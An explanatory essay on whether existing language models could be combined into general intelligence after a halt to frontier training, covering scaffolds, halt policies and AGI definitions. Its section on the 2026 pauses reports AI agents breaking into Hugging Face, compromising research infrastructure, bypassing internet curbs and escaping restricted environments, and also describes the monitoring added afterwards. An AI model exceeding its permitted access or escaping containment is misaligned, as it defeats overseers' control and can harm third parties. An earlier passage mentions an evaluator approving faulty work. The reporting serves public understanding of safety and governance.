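# Could existing language models be combined into a general intelligence if frontier training stopped?

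## The argument and its premises

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes a likely continuation, piece by piece. ChatGPT and Claude are language models with a conversational interface. Developers have made such systems more capable largely by training new ones with more data and computation. Frontier training refers to the runs that produce models more capable than any before them. Proposals to stop or suspend it go back at least to the spring of 2023, when a number of critics called for a six-month pause.

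Some people argue that stopping frontier training would not prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do the range of cognitive work humans do, because existing models could serve as its parts. A developer could run many copies side by side, give each copy one job (in some versions of the argument, the job of a particular brain area), and have some of the copies write the code that connects the others. The result might be a general intelligence even though nobody had trained a larger model. Whether this is plausible depends on several separate claims, some about definitions and some about engineering.

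### Weights, calls and context windows

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which Meijer, in *Virtual Machinations*, counts in billions or even trillions. To set the weights, a training program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's guess at the next piece with the actual next piece, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the guess. It repeats this an enormous number of times, and the result is a very large file. A model is frozen once nobody changes its weights any more, and the argument concerns systems built from frozen models.

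Using a model does not change its file. In one call, a person or program sends a request and gets text back. The computer running the model splits the request into tokens (words or parts of words), computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The model stores nothing from the call, so a second call can build on the first only if the new request includes the earlier exchange. Chat interfaces include it without showing the user.

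The context window is the limit on how much text a model can take into account in one call. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in early 2023, started with a window of about 8,000 tokens, perhaps a dozen pages of English. Windows are much larger now, but a model may not work equally well throughout one. In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic reported that models tend to lose coherence on long tasks as the window fills, and that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 also tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared the limit. He dealt with this by clearing the window and starting again with a written handover.

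An instance is one running copy of a model with its own prompt and context. A single file of weights can serve thousands of instances at once. They all have the same abilities and gaps, and differ only in the text each has received.

### How a scaffold chains calls

A model's scaffold, or harness, is the ordinary software around it. The scaffold passes text to the model, stores its output, runs tools such as a web browser, and determines the next call. According to AISafety.info's *What is scaffolding*, the term does not usually cover code that alters the model's internals, so adding a scaffold leaves a frozen model unchanged.

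Suppose a school wants to know what coaches will cost for a trip with 130 pupils and 12 staff, when a coach has 49 seats and costs £620 for the day. A single call to the model could answer this, but the small numbers make the mechanism easy to follow. The scaffold first sends the question to one instance of the model, the planner, with an instruction only to split it into steps. The planner returns three steps: add up the passengers, find the number of coaches, and multiply by the price. The scaffold stores the list and sends the first step, in a fresh call, to a worker instructed to carry out one step. The worker returns 142. In another call, the scaffold sends the step and the worker's answer to a checker, with an instruction to return either the word "pass" or an objection. The checker returns "pass", and the scaffold saves 142 in its notes.

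On the next step the worker divides 142 by 49, gets 2.9 and returns "2 coaches". The checker returns the objection that two coaches seat only 98. A rule in the scaffold, written in ordinary code, then sends the step back to a worker with the objection attached. This time the worker returns 3, and the last step gives £1,860. The checker passes both answers.

That makes nine calls to one set of weights. The planner, worker and checker differ only in their prompts, and the only thing passed between them was text the scaffold copied from one request into another. If the checker had approved "2 coaches", the last step would have multiplied correctly and returned £1,240, with no sign of an error.

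Real systems can have the same structure. The Anthropic engineer built one on Claude Opus 4.5 to write whole applications. Its planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator writes the program one feature at a time, and an evaluator opens the running program in a browser, clicks through it and grades it. The instances communicate through files. He gave the system and a single instance the same one-sentence request for a tool for making retro video games. The single instance produced a tool that looked right, but the game did not respond to the player. The larger system, which cost over twenty times as much, planned 16 features and produced a playable game, though it had rough physics and a wall the player could not get past.

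This was one request, judged by the engineer who had built the system, so it is more useful as an illustration of the mechanism than as a measure of the gain. At first the evaluator found real faults but approved the work anyway, and the engineer had to revise its prompt several times. When a stronger model, Opus 4.6, came out, he could drop the feature-by-feature structure and run the evaluator only once, at the end, because the new model could do some of the scaffold's work unaided. If frontier training stopped, no stronger model would arrive, and any further improvement of this kind would have to come from scaffolds.

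A comparison from the spring of 2023 treats the whole arrangement as a computer. The model is the processor, and the context window is the working memory, which is small and holds everything the processor can operate on directly. The files and databases where the scaffold keeps text between calls are the disk, tools are the peripherals, and the scaffold is the program. Meijer similarly describes language models as "neural computers" that their users can program. The comparison appeals to people who expect much from frozen models, since an unchanging chip can run programs its designers never thought of. *Scaffolded LLMs*, a June 2023 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, even notes in a footnote that a model can imitate a NOR gate, a logic element from which engineers can build any digital circuit. It adds that computing this way would be ridiculously inefficient.

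The comparison between a language model and a processor fails on reliability. A processor instruction has one correct result, and the chip produces it practically every time, so programmers can build many layers of software without thinking about the lowest one. A request to a model such as "Summarise this page" has many acceptable results and some bad ones, and it may return different text on different days. Model calls are also slow. If about 100 tokens of output count as one operation, GPT-4 in 2023 performed roughly one operation a second, compared with billions for an ordinary chip, though each did far more than a chip's instruction.

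### Four arrangements that are easy to confuse

People use "combining models" for several different things, and evidence about one of them often does not carry over to another.

| Arrangement | The parts | How information passes | What it takes to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaining copies of one model | Instances with the same weights and different prompts | As text, through a scaffold | Prompts and ordinary code |
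| Joining different models | Models with different weights, sometimes alongside other software | As text, images or other data, through a scaffold | The same, plus access to each model |
| Mixture-of-experts layers | Sub-networks inside one model | As internal numbers, while the model computes each token | A training run |
| Longer reasoning in one call | A single instance that produces intermediate steps before its answer | Within the context window | A prompt, or special training for better results |

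The coach example chains copies of one model. Combining different models can save money or add an ability. *Scaffolded LLMs* describes a system called SwiftSage, in which a small, cheap model handles simple decisions and a large model handles harder ones. It also describes a system in which GPT-4 builds software tools for a smaller model to use. A scaffold can also pass a chess position to a chess engine and so play far better than the language model would alone.

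The name "mixture-of-experts" in the table is misleading, because it describes a single model. Some of the model's layers contain many sub-networks, called "experts", and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The router and the experts are trained together, and an expert need not correspond to any subject a human would recognise. Existing mixture-of-experts models would remain available as components after a halt, but building a more capable one would require the kind of training run that the halt rules out.

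Longer reasoning in one call matters because it is an alternative to chaining calls. Both use more inference compute, the computation used to run a model rather than train it. When nine calls outperform one, the cause may be the division of labour or the extra computation, so a fair test has to give the single call as much compute as the nine combined.

### Where the idea came from

The idea that general intelligence might belong to a collection of systems predates the language models people now want to combine. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) described AI systems by the services they provide, such as translating a text or recognising an image, and objected to picturing advanced AI as a single mind pursuing goals. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as something that delivers bounded results for a task using bounded resources in bounded time. Complex services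 can consist of simpler ones, some of which only coordinate others. Drexler called the full range of services Comprehensive AI Services, and in a talk published as EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018) he explained that "comprehensive" in his term corresponds to "general" in AGI.

For Drexler, the range crucially includes the service of developing new services. He reasoned that if advances in AI gradually automate all human tasks, and the unautomated parts of AI research are human tasks, then those advances will gradually automate AI research as well. The collection can therefore keep growing without any one system rewriting itself. But training continues throughout his scenario. The automation he could cite in 2019 consisted largely of programs that searched for better network designs and training methods. His model supports the claim that a system of parts can be general much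 more than it supports the claim that the parts available when training stopped would be enough.

GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, and within weeks hobbyists were writing programs that called it in a loop. Kahn (2023) describes how the two best-known ones began in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh, released Auto-GPT (now AutoGPT) on 30 March. It broke a user's goal into smaller tasks and worked through them with GPT-4, using a database as a kind of memory. Yohei Nakajima, an investor in Seattle who did not consider himself a software developer, wanted to see whether GPT-4 could run a start-up by itself. He ended up with a program for working through tasks, which a friend nicknamed BabyAGI.

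The *BabyAGI* README gives the program's length as only 140 lines, 105 of them code. Belcic and Stryker's *What is BabyAGI?* divides the cycle it repeats into task creation, execution and prioritisation. The model carries out a task, the program stores the result in a database that it can search by meaning, and further calls to the model propose new tasks and reorder the list. Nakajima's original version only produced text, but other developers soon added the ability to act on the internet. He wrote in the README that he did not mean to imply that the program was AGI, and Kahn also stressed that it was not. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist whom Kahn interviewed, nevertheless thought such agents could be much more powerful than the models inside them. He saw cost as the most immediate danger, since a program that loops without stopping keeps running up charges for model calls.

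Herd (2023) expected more from these loops. In *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, he predicted that they would very likely "dramatically enhance the effective intelligence" of the model at their centre, because they added executive function, reflection on one's own progress, and memory of past episodes, all of which human thinking depends on. He developed this idea into a proposal for what the Alignment Forum calls language model cognitive architectures. He labelled his claim a forecast and conceded that the programs of the day were limited and error-prone.

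Progress was slower than he had expected, and he later gave three reasons. Step-by-step reasoning had worked less well by default than he had assumed, and improving it took specialised training, as in OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. Agents had also been bad at reading web pages until models could process images of them. Both improvements came from better models, so builders would have lacked them if training had stopped in 2023 but would keep them if it stopped today. The third reason was that developers had been more enthusiastic about models than about agents, so there may be better scaffolds that nobody has yet tried hard to build.

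Despite the delay, Herd still thought it pretty likely that agents of this kind would be the first transformative AGIs. *Scaffolded LLMs* also treats scaffolded models as a plausible and likely path to AGI, but only for the sake of discussion. It calls this a very strong assumption and sets aside the case in which the general intelligence comes from a better core model. A commenter on *Scaffolded LLMs* thought scaffolding alone was unlikely to produce AGI, but that an eventual AGI would quite likely include some. AISafety.info has since noted that scaffolds had not brought the rapid progress towards AGI that some people hoped for, and that nobody knows the limits of scaffolding. The more recent "patchwork AGI" hypothesis revives Drexler's picture with language-model agents as the parts.

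Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI in the 2000s, made a detailed case against relying on language models alone in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023). He called the models of that year "closed-scope" systems. Their scope looks wide to an individual user because it covers so much of what people have put on the internet, but he argued that it remains tied to the state of human knowledge at the time of training. Humans, by contrast, keep moving beyond what their predecessors could do. He concluded that incrementally improving such models was not a practical route to an AI with all of the intellectual capabilities people have, given the computing power anyone could realistically obtain.

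Goertzel also thought it plausible that language models could be significant components of such an AI. People who favour composing existing models sometimes cite him for this, but his definitions don't support them well. The systems he doubted include hybrids in which a language model does most of the coordinating and calls on other software, such as a mathematics engine. AutoGPT and a team of Claude instances both fit that description. He had hopes for systems in which the language model is one of many diverse components and does not supply most of the intelligence. Buckner suggests a similar role in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, where he proposes that language models could serve as the inner speech of a larger architecture. Goertzel was writing about the models of mid-2023 and expected particular weaknesses to disappear quickly, but his objection rests on the closed scope, which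 he attributed to the design of the whole category.

### The eight premises

Someone who believes that existing models would suffice after a halt is committed to something like the following.

1. **A halt leaves existing models usable.** Weights are files, and stopping new training runs does not in itself delete them or switch off the computers that run them.
2. **General intelligence can belong to a system of parts.** If AGI by definition had to be a single model, no arrangement of models would qualify, however much work it could do.
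3. **Modules can supply functions that a single model lacks.** A module is a part of the system with one function, such as keeping a memory of past events or checking plans. It may be a prompted instance, a separate model or plain code.
4. **Builders can keep long chains of calls correct.** One undetected slip spoiled the price of the coaches in a run of nine calls. A project that occupies a skilled person for months might need many thousands.
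5. **Combining instances adds ability, and does more than spend extra compute.** Copies of one model share its blind spots, so a checker may miss exactly what the worker missed.
6. **The system can learn without new weights.** Whatever it finds out on the job has to go into notes, databases or code, and later calls have to make good use of it.
7. **Modules that write code let the system extend itself.** Otherwise human programmers have to foresee and build every part.
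8. **The total gain is large enough.** All the improvements together have to cover the distance between the best frozen model and AGI.

The argument could hold without some of these premises. If instances gained nothing from working together, a single long chain might still be enough, provided its builders could keep it correct. If the system could not extend itself, people could extend it by hand, though more slowly. The argument does need usable models, because otherwise there would be nothing to combine. A person can also accept that every mechanism works to some degree and still reject the conclusion, because the last premise is about how much the mechanisms achieve.

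That premise can be written as an inequality, though there is no single agreed scale for general ability. Let *M* be the ability of the best model in existence when training stops, *g* the gain from everything built around it, and *T* the level that counts as AGI. The argument requires *M* + *g* ≥ *T*. Every new frontier model raises *M* and so lowers the gain required, so the argument can fail for a halt in 2023 and succeed for a later one. The gain also depends on the model, as the Anthropic engineer found when parts of his harness became unnecessary, so a figure for *g* from an old model may not hold for a new one.

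## What a halt to frontier training would leave in use

If companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, people could still use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as they do today, as the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez notes in 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026). Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* claims that current capabilities are enough for years of innovation and economic growth, though the full benefit would require more data centres.

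Both claims are about how useful the models are. A team trying to build AGI out of them would want to do things most users never do, such as running thousands of instances at once, giving them tools, and perhaps retraining some for special jobs. Some rules that people call a halt would allow all of this, and others would forbid most of it.

### Four kinds of halt

Developers train language models in stages. The first and most expensive is pretraining on a huge body of text. Post-training is everything after that. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller amount of chosen material, such as good answers to medical questions. It also includes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely.

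A regulator who caps the size of training runs forbids any single run that uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Under the cap, developers can still pretrain new models, fine-tune old ones and connect either kind into larger systems. They may even keep producing models more capable than any before, because capability depends on the efficiency of the training method as well as the number of operations. If researchers find a method that needs half the operations for the same result, a run at the cap will match a run twice its size that uses the old method.

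A ban on new pretraining would still let developers improve the models they have, perhaps by a lot. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi quotes an August 2026 statement by the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who thought that the latest advances, in areas such as mathematics and hacking, "mostly stem from scaling-up long-horizon post-training". If he is right, a pretraining ban would not restrict the main source of recent gains. This was an informed opinion, given in a policy argument without measurements.

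A ban on all training, including fine-tuning, would freeze the weights of every model it covered. Builders could still write prompts and scaffolds, add tools, keep notes in a database and use more computation on each task. They could adopt a new algorithm that made models cheaper to run or searched better among a model's answers, but they could not use a better training method while the ban lasted. Taken literally, the ban would also stop people from training spam filters, so a real law would have to define which models it covers.

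The strictest of the four halts also forbids running models with tools, including programs that execute code. People could still ask a chatbot questions. The system that priced the school coaches might still be allowed, since its scaffold only copied text from one request to another, but a regulator who defined tools broadly could count the scaffold as one. A module that writes code would lose most of its value, because the system could not run its code.

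The table assumes that each rule contains nothing beyond its definition.

| Kind of halt | Composed systems | Fine-tuned modules | More inference compute | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the size of a run | Allowed | Allowed below the cap | Allowed | Allowed, and they make each permitted run more productive |
| Ban on new pretraining | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Usable for fine-tuning and for running models |
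| Ban on all training | Allowed, from existing models | Only those that already exist | Allowed | Usable for running and connecting models |
| Ban on all training and on tool use | Text-only systems at most | Only those that already exist, without tools | Allowed for text-only work | Usable for text-only work |

Under a training cap or a pretraining ban, builders could still fine-tune existing models and would have little reason not to. They would train the planner on planning and the checker on finding mistakes. If such a system reached AGI, it would show that a halt that allowed fine-tuning had failed, but not that frozen models had been enough. The argument about frozen models applies to a ban on all training that still lets people run models with tools.

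### A hundred models under one cap

In an online discussion of pauses, one commenter described how a developer might use a composed system to get around a cap on training compute. Suppose the cap is 10²⁸ operations. The developer trains many specialised models, each just under the cap, and puts them in one data centre so that they can exchange requests quickly. Training a hundred such models would take nearly 10³⁰ operations in total, or nearly a hundred times the cap for one model. For comparison with the 10²⁸ cap, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) gives 10²⁵ as the point where the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and 10²⁶ as the reporting threshold in an American executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

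The commenter was thinking of the brain, which has specialised modules and relatively small areas for executive functions. In his version, the developer also gives the whole system difficult tasks and trains it on the results. Where the system keeps scoring badly, software adds a new module, because further training can damage an existing module's abilities.

A hundred training runs of 10²⁸ add up to 10³⁰, but they are less useful than one run of that size because each of the hundred models has to learn grammar and general knowledge for itself. Starting every module from one shared base would avoid this repetition but reduce the total compute. If the base uses half the cap and specialised training of each module uses the other half, every module stays within the limit, but the total falls to about 5 × 10²⁹. The modules would also have to communicate through requests, whereas the parts of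 a single large model share internal numbers at every step.

The plan also depends on what counts as one training run. If the final stage adjusts the weights of all hundred models together, a regulator could reasonably treat them as one model and add up the operations used to train them, which would put the developer far over the cap. A developer who trained each model separately would have a better case for counting the runs separately, but would lose some of the benefit of training the models to work together.

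Another participant suggested limiting each actor to perhaps one training run near the cap per year. A company would then need a century to train a hundred modules, but it could finish in a year by using a hundred shell companies, so the participant added that regulators would need complete financial records and audits. The original commenter doubted that this would work on governments, which could sign an agreement and then never inspect their own secret laboratories.

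Others in the discussion pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors already visit nuclear sites under treaty. If a country expelled them, others would assume it was building a weapon, and it could expect sanctions or air strikes. For AI, one participant proposed that on-site inspectors, or controls built into the chips, sample the training data several times a day. The nuclear comparison is limited because enriched uranium is hard to make and hide, while anyone who has a model's weights can copy them like any other file. Inspectors would therefore need to catch a forbidden training run before it finished.

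This plan involves training new models. If the cap were higher than the largest training run so far, each of the hundred modules might be more capable than any model that exists today. The plan is a good argument against a badly written cap, but it provides little evidence of what a team could do with existing models.

### What the proposals would forbid

Karnofsky (2023), then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes a much broader halt in *We're Not Ready*. He wanted a global pause on "general enhancement of AI capabilities beyond the current state of the art", and said he would expect one if everyone shared his views about the risks. The pause would also cover building more hardware for large training runs and any algorithmic research that could contribute much to such an enhancement. The quoted wording would cover a project to assemble AGI from frozen models even if the project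 never trained anything. Work on narrow applications such as search would continue, though Karnofsky conceded that no policy could perfectly separate it from general enhancement.

He went beyond training runs because of what he called "post-training enhancements", advances that let people do more with an existing AI without a new, expensive run. His examples were better fine-tuning methods and datasets, new plugins and tools, and new ways of drawing out step-by-step reasoning. Even in 2023 he found it hard to rule out that such enhancements, or a modest increase in scale, would produce a model capable of catastrophe. He also reasoned that if someone stole a model's weights and spread them, the model might become more dangerous years later as people found better ways to use it.

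This supports the idea that existing models can improve after a halt, but Karnofsky's claim was about danger, and a system can be dangerous long before it is general. He worried that a ban on large runs alone would let methods and hardware accumulate, making progress extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. He still thought a broadly supported American moratorium on runs beyond the current scale, though less strict than his ideal pause, would probably be good even with no limit on post-training enhancements. He had very low confidence in that judgement. He also disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, Anthropic's president.

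Laws based on training compute have the same gap. Caputo pointed out that the AI Act's rules for the most capable AI apply to "models", not to "systems" or "agents". If a company connected ten models, each trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, the total would be 9 × 10²⁵, nine times the Act's threshold, but no single model would reach it. The European Commission can also classify a model by its capabilities, but Caputo expected regulators to rely on compute in practice because it gives them a definite cutoff. He noted that the drafters of the accompanying code of practice were trying to close the gap between models and systems.

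Part of Caputo's case now looks weaker. In January 2025, he relied on reports that pretraining was running into diminishing returns and that companies were turning to longer reasoning instead. But in November 2026 the head of Anthropic described six weeks without pretraining as a very substantial delay, which suggests that pretraining still mattered. The gap between models and systems exists whether or not the returns from pretraining are diminishing.

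A regulator could limit what a model can do instead of capping compute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers this approach, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Under his proposal, an agency would set capability thresholds, and the government could block the training or deployment of models that crossed them without matching improvements in safety. He did not specify the thresholds. Whether such a rule would cover composed systems depends on how the agency tests models. If it tests the bare model, a builder could stay below the threshold and then pass it by adding a scaffold. Testing the model inside the best available scaffold would take this into account, but the result would go out of date when somebody built a better one.

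The broadest controls would track AI chips. One published draft of an international agreement, written for a halt that might last decades, includes ways to locate and monitor existing chips. Chips that train models can also run them, so inspectors monitoring the chips could check for either activity. A compute cap enforced through company paperwork would not let inspectors see how people use finished models.

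Politicians and companies have mostly not said what a halt would mean for existing models. In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta demanding that they "pause AI development". In the letter, which thezvi reprints, he cited the companies' own promises. Anthropic had committed in 2023 to pause scaling or delay the deployment of new models under certain conditions, while Meta and OpenAI had spoken of stopping "development". None of the passages he quoted mentions what happens to models already in use. Many AI researchers signed a separate letter that summer asking for the ability to slow development later, not for an immediate halt. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

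### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI briefly paused some of its training in 2026. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It then paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI said the pause "did not halt all research".

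OpenAI also restricted the use of models it had already trained. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. It later restored more limited code execution and assessed each workload before letting it resume. Automated monitors now watch much of the remaining tool use, which adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute being monitored. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. A composed system working for weeks under rules like these would cost more to run and might stop without warning.

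OpenAI's September pause came closest to the strictest kind of halt. It began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) quotes the company as pausing "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as resuming RL training and "internal inference" on 1 October. The word "internal" suggests that the pause applied to the company's own work and not to customers' use.

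OpenAI announced only on 23 October that it had resumed training, and said it had barred internet access for that training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before restarting, it had set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape. OpenAI therefore had to use agents with tools to decide when such agents were safe to use again. A long halt of this kind would probably need similar exemptions for security testing, and a builder might try to pass off other work as such testing.

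These episodes show that a halt might not leave existing models usable. OpenAI stopped training because of what its agents did with tools, so it restricted tools as well. A government that imposed a halt after a similar incident might do the same, which would severely limit composed systems. A halt prompted by worry about larger models would be more likely to leave composed systems alone.

Anthropic's delay in November was of this second kind. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted to protect its weights better and improve alignment, the match between a model's behaviour and its developers' intentions, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a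 Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) adds that smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei expected to make up for some of the lost time.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that outsiders cannot check the dates, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining starts. It accepts that there was probably some delay, because Anthropic also disclosed one in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the period on post-training anyway.

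Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates the effect in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). In the group's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Amodei had called six weeks very substantial, but he was comparing it with the few months that usually separate the leading American companies.

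In Lifland's model, a rule about finished models has a larger effect than the pretraining delay. Anthropic also decided to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build more capable ones, with an exemption for safety work. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept this up throughout a period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. For the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, the estimated delays are about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. These estimates have wide uncertainty, and the comparison is not quite fair because the waiting period applies to every new model, while the pretraining delay happened once. Still, they suggest that restricting the use of a trained model can matter as much as delaying the next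 one.

A model can also exist without being available to most people. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), Anthropic has postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and held back new ones from the general public. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count such release delays as slowing AI, because capabilities inside the companies keep growing. But the delays do affect who could build a composed system after a halt. The developer of the best existing model could build on its ability *M*, while everyone else would start from the best model they could rent or download and would need a larger gain from the system around it.

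## When a system of parts counts as general intelligence

The best-known definitions of machine intelligence give little support to the objection that a system cannot be an AGI, whatever it does, if it is made of many programs. Suppose a developer who is still allowed to run existing models connects a thousand instances to a database, a web browser and a chess engine. The definitions differ over which of this system's achievements count and how much it has to achieve. In the inequality *M* + *g* ≥ *T*, a stricter definition raises *T* and may also disqualify part of *g*.

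### Performance, whatever is inside

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions in response. An environment is whatever it deals with, such as a game, an exam or a job. They turn the definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

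Here π is the agent and μ an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the weight. An environment with a 20-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 30-bit description. Nobody can compute K exactly, so the formula defines intelligence but isn't a practical way to measure it.

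The formula sets no condition on how π works, so a thousand instances and their scaffold count as one agent if the whole system takes in observations and produces actions. Legg and Hutter defend this against two thought experiments. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses convincingly by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table. John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding a word. Legg and Hutter reply that they care only about performance, and in Searle's case about the performance of the whole system. If they are right, a composed system can be called intelligent even if nobody has found a part of it that understands.

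Narrow systems do badly on this measure. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. Legg and Hutter argue that a crude program that records which actions led to rewards would score higher. Connecting a chess engine to a language model therefore adds almost nothing to the model's score. Legg and Hutter also point out that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. A language model with a chess engine would be somewhere in between. After a rule change, the model would have to play without the engine or rewrite the engine, and success would depend on the model.

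The formula gives a continuous scale, with no threshold for AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose co-authors include Legg and Hutter, places AGI at roughly the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks. The report accepts that a single superintelligence might consist of millions of instances. To avoid distinguishing individuals from collectives, it requires a superintelligence to outperform groups of tens of thousands of experts who work on one problem for ten years. It still compares AGI with one person, so a builder may use as many instances as the hardware allows and only has to match one ordinary adult.

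### Bought skills and learned skills

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, objects to judging intelligence by skill at particular tasks. AGI is popularly defined as a system that can automate most economically valuable work, which ARC Prize considers a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence. Developers can raise a system's skill with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge, which hides how well the system copes with anything new. ARC Prize takes its own definition from François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which measures how efficiently a system acquires skills across a range of tasks, given its starting knowledge, its experience and how far it had to generalise. Under this definition, an AGI is a system that learns as efficiently as humans do.

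Suppose two systems learn a card game they have never seen and reach the same standard, one after 20 games and the other after 20,000. By Chollet's measure, the one that needed 20 games is more intelligent. If a third system plays just as well because its builder included a module for that game, its play is not evidence of intelligence. The chess engine is such a module. A composed system can count as intelligent under Chollet's definition, but only on the basis of what it learns after assembly.

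A system made of frozen models can still learn, even though the models' weights don't change. Genewein and colleagues note that the formula in *Universal Intelligence* fits a learning algorithm better than a finished model. A fair test of a language model would cover its design and training method, and would average its performance over a whole lifetime of learning. The formula's agent chooses each action based on everything that has happened so far, but a frozen model sees only its context window. If a scaffold saves notes and puts the relevant ones into later requests, events from months ago can affect what the system does today. The system can then learn in a way the model alone cannot, which makes it the better candidate for AGI on a learning-based definition. To qualify, it would still have to learn new skills about as quickly as a person.

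Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence leaves out efficient use of computing power, which is different from efficient learning. They argue that a rat that could learn and solve problems like a human would not count as more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. By the same reasoning, a composed system that needs thousands of model calls to reach a conclusion a person reaches in a minute is no less intelligent for being inefficient.

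### Workarounds for missing abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this comparison measurable, the paper adapts the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on test results. The resulting test covers ten domains worth ten points each, and an AGI would score 100.

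| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Stronger models have appeared since, so these totals understate what a builder could start from now. Combining models is attractive because the profile is uneven. If a builder joined GPT-5 to perfect vision and hearing models and lost nothing in the connection, the total would rise from 57 to 67. Filling every gap except long-term memory storage would bring it to 90.

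Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 points and no long-term storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do, so they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the simple average because exceptional performance in one domain can hide a complete lack of ability in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, criticises equal weights for a similar reason. A system that scored 90% on speed would get nine points towards general intelligence even if it could retain nothing from one session to the next. Replacing the simple average with a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 a total of zero.

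Adding up the best score in each domain also assumes that the modules work together without loss. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that most complex tasks draw on several abilities at once. To follow a film, for example, a viewer must combine sight, hearing and working memory. If a vision module sends the language model only one sentence about each scene, it may leave out a character's glance that explains the next scene.

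Composed systems face a more serious difficulty in what Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions", where a strength in one area covers for a weakness in another. Models have no lasting memory, so practitioners put entire codebases into the context window, which is expensive and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Practitioners also attach search tools to models that cannot reliably recall what they learned in training. Reynolds describes such methods as a way to "fake persistence". Much of what a scaffold does is cover for weaknesses in this way, so most of *g* is lost if contortions never count.

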